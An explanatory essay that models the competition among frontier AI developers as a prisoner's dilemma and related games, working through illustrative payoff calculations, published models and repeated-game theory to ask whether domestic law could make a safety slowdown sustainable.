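# The Prisoner's Dilemma Between AI Developers, and Whether Domestic Law Can Make a Safety Slowdown Possible

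## The prisoner's dilemma and the claim about law

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of their employees signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as a request that the US government help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. A slowdown, or pacing, means deliberately reducing the rate at which AI systems grow more capable. A pause is the extreme case, in which progress stops temporarily. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Much of their concern was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

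According to the signatories, developers that want a slowdown do not slow down alone because each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reprinted the full text containing that phrase. A company that held back alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, and the dangerous systems would arrive anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called this a "classic prisoner's dilemma" for companies and countries alike. A remedy often proposed is to bind every developer to the same rules. An opinion article in the Financial Express argued that safety would then stop being a competitive disadvantage, because no company would need to fear that its own delay would hand the lead to another.

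The name has an exact meaning, and the case for the remedy leans on it.

### Two prisoners and two developers

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, moves open to each player, and payoffs, which rank the possible outcomes from each player's point of view. A payoff can stand for profit, safety or anything else a player cares about.

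The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) tells the story that gave the dilemma its name. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

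In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not settle into constant defection, although the theory of the day suggested they should. Soon afterwards, the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists. Flood and Dresher were interested in non-cooperative games, in which the players cannot make binding agreements. That condition matters a great deal for the argument about law, because the prisoners would be playing a different game if they could sign an enforceable contract to stay silent.

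In the AI version, the players are developers. Each can slow, holding back capability work so that safety work can keep up, or race, advancing as fast as possible. A developer's four possible payoffs are T (temptation) for racing alone, R (reward) when both slow, P (punishment) when both race, and S (sucker's payoff) for slowing alone. Each cell of the matrix lists developer A's payoff first.

| | B slows | B races |
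|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | R, R | S, T |
| **A races** | T, S | P, P |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. If B slows, A does better by racing, which yields T, than by slowing, which yields R. If B races, A still does better by racing, which yields P, than by slowing, which yields S. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, the best move whatever the other player does. The payoffs are symmetric, so B races too, and each gets P although each would have preferred R.

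*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies the two comparisons to AI. When competitors hold back, a developer that accelerates gains a first-mover advantage and may capture the whole market, since network effects, data and talent tend to gather around the leader. When competitors accelerate, a developer that holds back risks being permanently displaced. The paper also says that the harm from acceleration falls on everyone, whoever builds the system, which is why P ranks below R.

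The outcome in which both developers race is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own move. It is the only Nash equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma. If both slow, either could raise its payoff from R to T by starting to race, so each party to an agreement to slow has a reason to break it from the day it begins.

Under this argument, each developer needs to know only its own payoffs. Even perfect trust would not help, because a developer that was certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by racing. The developers also need not be selfish. Two developers that cared only about a good outcome for humanity could still face the dilemma if each believed the outcome would be better with itself in the lead.

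The ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another, and it doesn't require comparing one developer's payoffs with another's. A large company and a small one can be in the same dilemma with very different sums at stake. The size of the payoffs matters once somebody proposes to change them, because a fine that deters one developer may be trivial to another.

Another variant, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma, needs only one player with a dominant strategy. Suppose B would prefer to slow if A slowed, and so ranks R above T, but A would race whatever B did. If B knows this, B expects A to race, and because B still ranks P above S, B races too. One developer's temptation to race can therefore be enough to make both race.

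The encyclopedia's second illustration is a trade. Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Whatever Rose does, Bill is better off keeping his cap, and the same is true for Rose, so the trade they both want doesn't happen. A mutual slowdown is the same kind of trade. Each developer gives up speed in return for the other slowing down, but each can keep its own speed whether or not the other slows down. People do make trades like Bill and Rose's, usually face to face or under contract law.

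There are more than two frontier developers, and each can choose among many speeds, so the matrix is a simplification. The version with many players is usually called a collective action problem. All the players would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it gains by defecting. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a description of the race to the bottom on safety in those terms.

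### Stag hunt, chicken and deadlock

Small changes in the ranking produce different games, and a race between developers can look much the same from outside in several of them.

In the stag hunt, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes it, two hunters have lost sight of each other. Each can keep to the plan and wait for the stag, which neither can bring down alone, or leave to catch a hare without help. Each prefers a share of the stag to a hare, but a hunter who waits after the other has left gets nothing. Here R is the best payoff, above T, so a developer does best to slow if the other slows, and still does best to race if the other races. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both slow and one where both race. Which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other, so some authors call it an assurance game or a trust dilemma.

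In chicken, P is the worst payoff. The textbook chapter *Social Dilemmas* illustrates the game with parents asked to bring refreshments to a school party. A busy parent would most like others to bring everything, would next prefer to share the work, and would rather do it all than have the party cancelled. Developers would be playing chicken if each thought an all-out race was so dangerous that it would rather fall behind than take part. Each would then hope to race while the other gives way.

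Racing is still the dominant strategy in deadlock, but P ranks above R, so both players prefer mutual racing to mutual slowing. Two developers who think a slowdown is a mistake are in deadlock, and both are content to race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each round of the race game is a deadlock, but the game as a whole can be a dilemma. Both players do better in any single round if both are unsafe, and only the risk of disaster that builds up over the rounds can leave them worse off in total than two safe players.

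| Game | Ordering | Best move if the other slows | Best move if the other races | Equilibria, leaving out random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Slow | Race | Both slow, or both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Race | Slow | One races and the other slows |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Race | Race | Both race |

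A law would have to do something different for each row of the table. Developers in a stag hunt want to slow down if they are sure the others will too, so reliable information about what rivals are doing could be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer would still be tempted to race even if it knew its rival would slow down, so the law would have to make racing less attractive. In deadlock, a law that slowed developers would override the wishes of both, and its supporters would have to justify it by the interests of everyone else.

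### The claim in five steps

The argument that domestic law can make a slowdown possible, and that the same remedy fails between countries, runs as follows.

1. Developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does best by racing whatever the others do, yet all prefer that all slow.
2. Promises do not bind them. A developer that has promised to slow still gains by racing.
3. A state can punish racing. If the expected penalty (the chance that the state detects and punishes a violation, multiplied by the size of the punishment) exceeds what a developer gains by racing, slowing becomes each developer's best move.
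4. States stand in the same relation to one another as developers do. Each gains by racing, and all would prefer that all slow.
5. No body can punish states as a state can punish companies, so nothing makes slowing each state's best move.

Step 1 is a claim about developers' preferences, which nobody can observe directly. Game-theoretic models can show which beliefs about risk and reward produce the ordering T > R > P > S. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses such a model to dispute the step, arguing that the game becomes a stag hunt once the players think a catastrophe is likely enough. Researchers also run experiments in which people or language models play such games, though the stakes are far lower than the real ones. What companies do and say is also evidence. Anthropic wrote in an essay, which Lawfare quoted, that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily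 pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Taken literally, this statement ranks R above T, as in a stag hunt. But a company has reasons to sound cautious, and others have been more suspicious of such statements. According to World Journal's *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信*, a Chinese-language commentary, the White House adviser David Sacks suggested that the leading companies were feigning a need to suspend antitrust law so that they could form a cartel.

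The companies' record is most relevant to step 2, because developers have made promises and outsiders can check some of them against later conduct. OpenAI's charter makes an unusually strong promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Developers also meet repeatedly, and the mathematician John Nash pointed out in comments on Flood's 1952 report that a repeated game without a fixed end has equilibria that a single round lacks, including one in which players cooperate until someone defects. A promise that no court enforces might therefore hold if a developer that broke it would lose the others' future cooperation.

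For step 3, models can show how large a penalty has to be and how reliably the state must detect violations. Finding out whether any state has such a law, or could pass and enforce one, requires looking at statutes, antitrust rules (which may forbid rivals to agree among themselves) and regulators' experience. The Financial Express article that argued for common rules also listed difficulties with them: a regulator may be certifying a system whose behaviour is still changing, somebody has to set the thresholds, and costly compliance could entrench the largest companies.

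Models with countries as players are relevant to step 4, but they reach different conclusions. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe how two countries such as the United States and China can get stuck in a position that neither can leave on its own without losing out, although both would benefit from leaving together. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume that superintelligent AI would bring a decisive military advantage and conclude that the race to it is a trust dilemma, because racing itself raises the risks of a great-power war and of losing control of the technology. Governments' stated policies are also evidence, with the same weakness as companies' statements.

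The main evidence for step 5 is the history of agreements between countries, especially on nuclear weapons, where rivals accepted limits without a world government to enforce them. Current politics also matters. Chatham House judges enforceable agreements on AI politically untenable for now because the United States prefers to shield its industry from regulation, and China cannot accept verification (checking that the other party keeps an agreement) if it requires outside access to confidential model weights and training processes.

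The two halves of the argument are connected because a law that slowed every American developer would resolve the prisoner's dilemma among those companies, but would also be a move by the United States in its game with China. The Financial Express article raised this worry, noting that economic competitiveness and national security become concerns when American companies slow down and companies elsewhere do not. A government that expects other states to race may therefore decline to pass the law in step 3, even if the law would work as intended at home.

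## When the race between developers is a prisoner's dilemma

Whether two developers are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much each gains by racing, how much racing raises the risk of a catastrophe, and how badly a catastrophe would hurt the developer itself. A simple model lets us calculate when the race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a different game. Its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and don't estimate any real company's prospects.

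### An illustrative model

Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If they make the same move, each gets 50. If only one races, it takes 90 and its slower rival gets 10. A catastrophe destroys the whole prize, with a probability of 2% if neither races, 10% if one does and 25% if both do. Each payoff is the developer's share multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe happens:

- R = 0.98 × 50 = 49
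- T = 0.90 × 90 = 81
- P = 0.75 × 50 = 37.5
- S = 0.90 × 10 = 9

This is a prisoner's dilemma, since T > R > P > S. A developer gains 32 more by racing than by slowing if its rival slows, and 28.5 more if its rival races. Both therefore race, and each ends up 11.5 worse off than if both had slowed.

So far a catastrophe costs a developer only its share of the prize. Suppose each developer also suffers a further loss L, in the same units as the prize. Each payoff then falls by L multiplied by the probability of catastrophe:

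- R = 49 − 0.02L
- T = 81 − 0.10L
- P = 37.5 − 0.25L
- S = 9 − 0.10L

If the rival slows, racing raises the risk from 2% to 10%, and a developer still prefers to race if the 32 it gains exceeds 0.08L, that is, if L is below 400. If the rival races, racing too raises the risk from 10% to 25%, and a developer prefers to race if the 28.5 it gains exceeds 0.15L, that is, if L is below 190. Both developers prefer mutual slowing to mutual racing at every value of L.

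The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when L is below 190. Between 190 and 400, it is a game of chicken, in which each developer races only if its rival slows. Above 400, slowing is each developer's best move whatever the other does, so neither needs a promise or a law to slow.

Now suppose the risk with one racer rises to 20% while the other two probabilities stay the same. T becomes 72 − 0.20L and S becomes 8 − 0.20L. Racing against a slow rival now adds 18 percentage points of risk for a gain of 23, so it is worthwhile only when L is below about 128. Racing when the rival is already racing adds only 5 points for a gain of 29.5, so it is worthwhile until L reaches 590. Between 128 and 590 the game is a stag hunt, in which each developer wants to do whatever the other does.

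| One-racer risk | L | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 47 | 71 | 12.5 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 300 | 43 | 51 | −37.5 | −21 | Chicken |
| 10% | 500 | 39 | 31 | −87.5 | −41 | Slowing is dominant |
| 20% | 100 | 47 | 52 | 12.5 | −12 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 300 | 43 | 12 | −37.5 | −52 | Stag hunt |
| 20% | 500 | 39 | −28 | −87.5 | −92 | Stag hunt |

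At L = 300, the two versions are the same when both developers slow and when both race. They differ only in the risk when one developer races, and this difference changes the game from chicken to a stag hunt. Because the prize has a fixed size, the change happens at a one-racer risk of 13.5%, halfway between the 2% risk when both slow and the 25% risk when both race. Below 13.5%, the second racer adds more risk than the first, and chicken lies between the prisoner's dilemma and the range where slowing is dominant. Above 13.5%, the first racer adds more risk, and a stag hunt lies between them instead.

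If one badly controlled system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the first developer to race adds most of the risk. The second developer to race adds more than the first if the danger comes mainly from close competition, in which each developer skips tests to stay ahead of the other.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a more elaborate model, where two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and slowing are both equilibria, and at high risk slowing is the only one. The danger in their model depends on the leading firm's capability, so a trailing firm that speeds up adds no risk until it takes the lead. This is consistent with the game resembling a stag hunt at intermediate risk.

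A stag hunt can still end in a race. With a one-racer risk of 20% and L = 150, the payoffs are R = 46, T = 42, P = 0 and S = −22. Compared with racing, slowing leaves a developer only 4 better off if its rival slows, but 22 worse off if its rival races. It should therefore slow only if it thinks its rival is at least 85% likely to slow. At L = 300 this threshold is 32%, so developers that fear a catastrophe more need less trust in each other.

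### How much of the catastrophe a developer counts

L is the part of a catastrophe's harm that a developer counts as its own loss, beyond its share of the prize. A catastrophe could harm the world far more than it harms any one company. Suppose the total harm is 10,000 on the model's scale, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% when only one developer races. A developer that counts 1% of the harm is then in a prisoner's dilemma, one that counts 3% is in a game of chicken, and one that counts 5% will slow down whatever its rival does.

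A company that cared only about profit could not lose more than it owned. Its L would be the value of its existing business, which could easily be less than 190 if the prize is a new market much larger than its current ones. The people who run the company would lose more, since they and their families would also suffer the catastrophe. A high L is therefore more plausible for a developer whose leaders act on their own fears than for one that follows its shareholders' financial interests. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs firms only their future profits, and they note that counting any of society's losses would shrink the range in which both firms always race.

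Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the effect of wanting to win a prize from the effect of ignoring the danger to other developers. In the paper, three developers each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three wipes out the business of all of them. Each developer considers only its own loss, which is a third of the damage its speed does to the industry. The paper covers the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

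| What drives the developers' choice | Computing power spent on capability | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for the prize, with a third of the added danger counted | 50% | 75% |
| Competition for the prize, with all of the danger from their own research counted | 3.1% | 33% |
| No reward for arriving before rivals, with a third of the added danger counted | 0.33% | 12% |
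| A common pace that maximises their joint payoff | 0.06% | 6% |

Either change slows the developers a great deal, because the two forces multiply each other. The figures for racing are assumptions. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing developers use half of their computing power on capability, and then set the strength of the competition so that the model reproduced that half. Competition for the prize explains 65% of the difference between racing and the common pace in the main case, but about 44% with a starting risk of 25%. Both percentages are averages over the order in which the two forces are removed. The common pace also does not account for harm to anyone other than the developers.

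A developer also has to believe that its own choice affects the risk. If a catastrophe were equally likely in all four cells of the matrix, L would lower every payoff by the same amount and could not change either developer's best move. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for states. The risk appears in every state's payoff and cancels out, so even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe does not deter them from racing. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that the risk falls only on the developer that ignores safety, which gives each developer a private reason for caution. The illustrative model lies between the two, because both developers suffer from a catastrophe but each can make it less likely.

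### How teams trade safety for speed

Besides slowing or racing, a developer can keep competing and give up a little safety at a time. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a contest between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

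A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger μ means that capability matters more, relative to skipping precautions, in deciding the winner.

Consider n teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, and all choose the same safety level. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

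1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning instead of losing to another team is worth s × e, so the cut brings an expected gain of εse/μ.
3. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins. It wins with probability 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain from cutting further equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of s = μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

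This equilibrium has the central feature of a prisoner's dilemma. Each team has a 1/n chance of winning whenever all teams choose the same level of safety, so all would be better off with complete safety. But when μ is smaller than en, a team gains by cutting its safety slightly from there, which gives the others reason to cut too.

The paper also covers two cases with more information. In the private case, each team knows only its own capability. In the public case, every team knows everyone's. Putting μ = 1.5 into the paper's formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

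| Information about capability | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 70% | 0% | 40% |
| Private | 50% | 75% | 33% | 58% |
| Public | 52% | 75% | 30% | 54% |

More enmity raises the value of beating the other teams, so it always increases the risk unless the risk is already zero. Lowering enmity works in the same direction as raising L in the illustrative model, since halving e from 1 to 0.5 makes a disaster twice as bad for a team as losing to a rival.

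Adding teams usually increases the risk too. The exception is the private case when capability matters a great deal. Only teams with low capability take risks there, and with more teams, the winner is less likely to be one of them. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, for example, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

Later models mostly agree that risk rises with the number of developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) identifies a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect to lose by reaching artificial general intelligence. It also finds that when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, they shift more of it from safety to speed. In Gan's model, the risk is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five, assuming the industry's total danger at a given pace stays constant as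 developers join. If each newcomer instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, each developer may slow down as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

A less intuitive result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team considers only its lead over the runner-up, and takes large risks if that lead is small. Public information can still be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little, as in the last two columns.

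This doesn't mean developers should hide everything from each other. The information in this model is about who is ahead, but developers in a stag hunt need to know whether their rivals have slowed. The teams in *Racing to the precipice* choose only once, so they cannot react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can react over time, and find that hidden capabilities make slowing harder to sustain.

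The competing teams in the model also cannot stay out of the race. Abraham and colleagues object that the model does not account for the incentives behind the teams' investment decisions. It shows why teams skimp on safety, but not whether they would have agreed to slow down if they could.

### The argument that the race is a stag hunt

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, does include the option of not building. It responds to two writers who think agreements to stop are hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement would be extremely unstable near superintelligence because a party could so easily break out. Hunter Ash wrote in 2026 that deterrence could not work unless the probability of doom was well above 50%.

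The essay's model has two players, who can be companies or countries, and each either builds superintelligence or pauses. Winning is worth W and losing to the other side's controlled AI costs the same amount. The winner loses control of its AI with probability q, which costs both players D. If neither builds, nothing happens. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gain and loss cancel out and only the risk of disaster remains. In the notation used here:

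- R = 0
- T = (1 − q)W − qD
- P = −qD
- S = −(1 − q)W − qD

P is greater than S whenever q is below 1, so a player always builds if the other one does. If the other pauses, building is better than pausing only when (1 − q)W is greater than qD, or equivalently when q is below W/(W + D). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that crossover and a stag hunt above it. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 50%, close to Ash's figure. It falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

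The illustrative model gives the same crossover as the essay when slowing carries no risk. With the 2% baseline risk removed and a 10% risk when one developer races, a developer facing a slow rival is indifferent between racing and slowing at L = 310. Compared with mutual slowing, it gains 40 if it races and wins (90 instead of 50) and loses 360 in a catastrophe (its share of 50 plus 310), so the ratio of loss to gain is nine to one. Restoring the baseline raises the threshold to 400, because a developer that slows still runs some risk.

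The models differ in what lies on either side of that point. With a one-racer risk of 10%, the illustrative model stops being a prisoner's dilemma at L = 190, long before the crossover, and it never becomes a stag hunt. The essay gets a stag hunt because it assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent anyone from building it, so only the winner's AI matters. Under that assumption, joining a race adds no risk, because two builders are no more dangerous than one.

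The result changes if each of the two AIs instead has its own independent probability q of causing a disaster. A developer whose rival is building then does better by building too only while q is below W/D. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is a prisoner's dilemma below 10% and a stag hunt only between 10% and about 11%. Above that, pausing is dominant. The essay's author acknowledged in a reply to a commenter that pausing could be each side's best move over the upper part of the range if a loser's misaligned AI (one that does not pursue the goals its developers intended) could also cause disaster. This supports the essay's broader case, since a game in which pausing is dominant is even further from a prisoner's dilemma than a stag hunt is. But if the second builder adds much more risk than the first, the game can become chicken, in which mutual pausing is not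 an equilibrium.

The essay concludes that an agreement between players in a stag hunt would not strictly need enforcement, and that verification is the hard part. As evidence that real decision-makers are above the crossover, it cites their public statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more, Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "probably non-negligible".

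Those statements support only part of the claim, because they are only about q, and the crossover also depends on how D compares with W. A commenter on the essay pointed out that winning could be as good as disaster would be bad, since the winner might shape the whole future or, more personally, avoid dying of old age. A leader who thought so could put q at 10% and still be in a prisoner's dilemma. The relevant probability is the risk from building while everyone else has paused, but an estimate of the overall danger from AI may also include risks from the race itself.

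### When developers disagree about the risk

So far both players have shared one estimate of the risk. Abraham and colleagues, who model a race between countries, also assume that both sides have the same information and perceive the same benefits and dangers. But developers' leaders do not all agree, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) shows why this matters by drawing up different payoff matrices for different views. The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma on the view that favours racing. The paper rejects that view, arguing that racing increases several kinds of risk.

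Two developers in the same situation can therefore believe they are playing different games. Suppose A and B both have L = 150 and agree on the risk when neither races and when both race. A thinks the risk is 10% if only one of them races, but B thinks it is 20%.

| | R | T | P | S | Game as that developer sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 46 | 66 | 0 | −6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **B** | 46 | 42 | 0 | −22 | Stag hunt |

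This is the common-knowledge prisoner's dilemma again. If B knows how A sees the game, both race, and neither gets the 46 each could have had. A might change its mind if evidence showed that a lone racer is more dangerous than A believed, or if a legal penalty were large enough to outweigh A's gain from racing.

*Why AGI is not like climate change*, an essay on a personal website, presents evidence of this kind as a reason for hope. If racing makes a developer more likely to lose control of what it builds, the reward for racing while the other developer holds back is smaller than it looks. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma only while both developers believe they can race and win.

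If the developers disagree more about the risk, one may slow alone. Suppose L is 450, B accepts the original estimates of 2%, 10% and 25%, and A thinks each is ten times too high. B then slows whatever A does, and A races. By B's estimate, slowing keeps the risk at 10% instead of 25%, but it gives the lead to A, the less worried developer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) finds the same possibility in a model where each state has its own risk threshold, and the leader may pause while the laggard still prefers to race.

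Developers who agree that racing is dangerous may also disagree about whose racing is the danger. In a 2023 Time article, Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about these risks, compared AI to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person thinks "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob" and worries that Bob might run first.

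Such confidence greatly widens the range of L over which developers see a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each developer thinks the risk is 5% if it races alone and 20% if its rival does, and keeps the other estimates. Racing against a slow rival then seems to add only 3 percentage points of risk, and joining a rival that already races seems to add 5. Both developers see a prisoner's dilemma until L reaches 590, although the game would stop being one at about 128 if both accepted the 20% figure for themselves. They cannot both be right that they are the more careful one, but each can sincerely believe it and race as a result. This is a serious difficulty for the August 2026 essay, because a chief executive can put the general risk of catastrophe at 10% or more and still think the company's own project is much safer.

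Developers would race in a prisoner's dilemma, but they would also race in a stag hunt without trust, in deadlock, or if they had misjudged the danger, so the fact that they are racing does not show which situation they are in. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes what people do from what is in their interest, with the example of chess champions who may play hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. A developer's behavior once it was sure that its rivals had slowed would be stronger evidence.

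## Whether rivals can sustain a slowdown without an enforcer

In the game described so far, each developer moves once and rivals have no chance to respond. Real developers train one model after another and watch each other's releases. A developer that races now may lead its rivals to race later, which can leave it worse off than if it had held back.

### The threat of a race

Suppose two developers play the same prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each slows down until the other races, then races forever, a strategy called a grim trigger. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer puts on the next round's payoffs relative to the current round's. It depends on the developer's patience and the chance that the game continues. If a developer would value the next round's payoffs at 95% of this round's if the game were certain to continue, but sees a 10% chance that it will end first, its δ is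 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86.

1. If both developers keep to the rule, each gets R in every round. The total is R + δR + δ²R + …, which equals R/(1 − δ).
2. If one of them breaks the rule, it gets T in that round and P in every later round, because both then race. Its total is T + δP/(1 − δ).
3. Keeping to the rule is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

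With T = 81, R = 49 and P = 37.5 from the illustrative model, the threshold is 32/43.5, or about 0.74. The developer with a δ of 0.86 is above it and would therefore keep to the slowdown without a court to enforce it. The threat to race is also credible, because once both developers are racing, each does best by racing as long as the other does.

This calculation treats the next round as equally likely whatever the developers do. If a catastrophe also ended the game, a racing developer would risk its own future payoffs. In that case, the threshold falls to about 0.59 with the illustrative model's probabilities of catastrophe.

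Repetition makes a slowdown possible but does not guarantee it, because racing in every round remains an equilibrium however patient the developers are. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), notes that theory identifies the possible equilibria of an industry but does not predict which one will emerge. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) reviews laboratory research on repeated games and likewise treats a workable cooperative equilibrium as necessary but not sufficient for much cooperation, because players also act on their beliefs about each other's strategies.

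### What weakens the threat

The slowdown can last only if the developers don't know which round will be the last. If they do know, both will race in that round, because there is no future restraint by the other left to lose. Since both will race in the last round whatever happens before it, neither has a reason to hold back in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

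A decisive prize similarly makes a slowdown harder to sustain, even when nobody knows the date. Suppose one round of racing alone gives a developer a probability w of gaining a lead that its rival can never close, so that it keeps receiving T whatever the rival does. The threshold then becomes (T − R)/((1 − w)(T − P)), which is 0.92 when w is 20%. When w is above about 26%, the threshold exceeds 1 and no amount of patience can sustain the slowdown. Recursive self-improvement is the most obvious way a developer might gain such a lead.

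Ivaldi and colleagues make the same point about ordinary markets, where a drastic innovation reduces both the value of future cooperation and the harm that rivals can inflict in return. Their subject is tacit collusion, in which companies keep prices high without any explicit agreement. The incentives are close to those in a slowdown, although the purpose is very different. In their simplest case, two firms share a monopoly profit. One that undercuts the other takes the whole profit for one period and then earns nothing extra, which gives a threshold of 0.5. Several changes to the market move that threshold:

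| Change to the market | Threshold for δ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n firms instead of two | 1 − 1/n | 0.67 with three firms, 0.80 with five |
| Rivals respond only after k periods | 0.5^(1/k) | 0.71 after two periods, 0.84 after four |
| An outsider enters in each later period with probability m | 1/(2 − m) | 0.67 if m is 50% |
| The smaller of two firms has a market share of s | 1 − s | 0.75 with a quarter of the market |
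| The market grows at a rate h per period | 1/(2(1 + h)) | 0.42 at 20% growth |

Cheating is more tempting when there are more rivals, because the cheat can take business from all of them and has a smaller share of the cooperative profit to lose. Firms also have less to lose from retaliation when they expect new competitors, who will erode profits whether or not anyone cheats. For AI developers, a new competitor could be a well-funded start-up or a company in another country, neither of which had joined the slowdown.

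Market growth by itself, by contrast, makes cooperation easier to sustain. In a market growing as fast as AI, future profits are large compared with today's, so the threat of losing them deters cheating more strongly. But Ivaldi and colleagues add that growing markets also attract entrants, and the combined effect may make cooperation harder.

Slow detection lets a developer that cheats collect the temptation payoff, T, for longer. With the AI payoffs, the threshold for sustaining cooperation rises from 0.74 to 0.86 if a rival needs two rounds to respond, and to 0.93 if it needs four.

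Cooperation is harder to sustain when rivals can't be certain whether one of them cheated. Ivaldi and colleagues describe firms that see only their own sales, so a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether a rival undercut it or demand collapsed. Firms must retaliate to deter cheating, so some price wars will start when nobody has cheated. The best the firms can do is make each war just long enough to deter cheating, and even endless wars cannot support cooperation if demand collapses in more than half of all periods. Developers could face the same difficulty when a rival releases a surprisingly strong model, because the rival might have broken its promise to slow down or found a more efficient way to train.

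### A race against a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the September 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, drops the fixed rounds. Two firms can change speed at any moment, and three quantities describe the state of the game:

- **A₁ and A₂** are the two firms' capabilities. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed.
- **X** is the safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

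The distance D is the higher of the two capabilities minus X. There is no danger when D is zero or less. When D is positive, a disaster can happen at any moment, and its hazard (probability per unit of time) never falls as D grows. During a pause, the danger continues until X catches up with the capability of the systems that firms have already built. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

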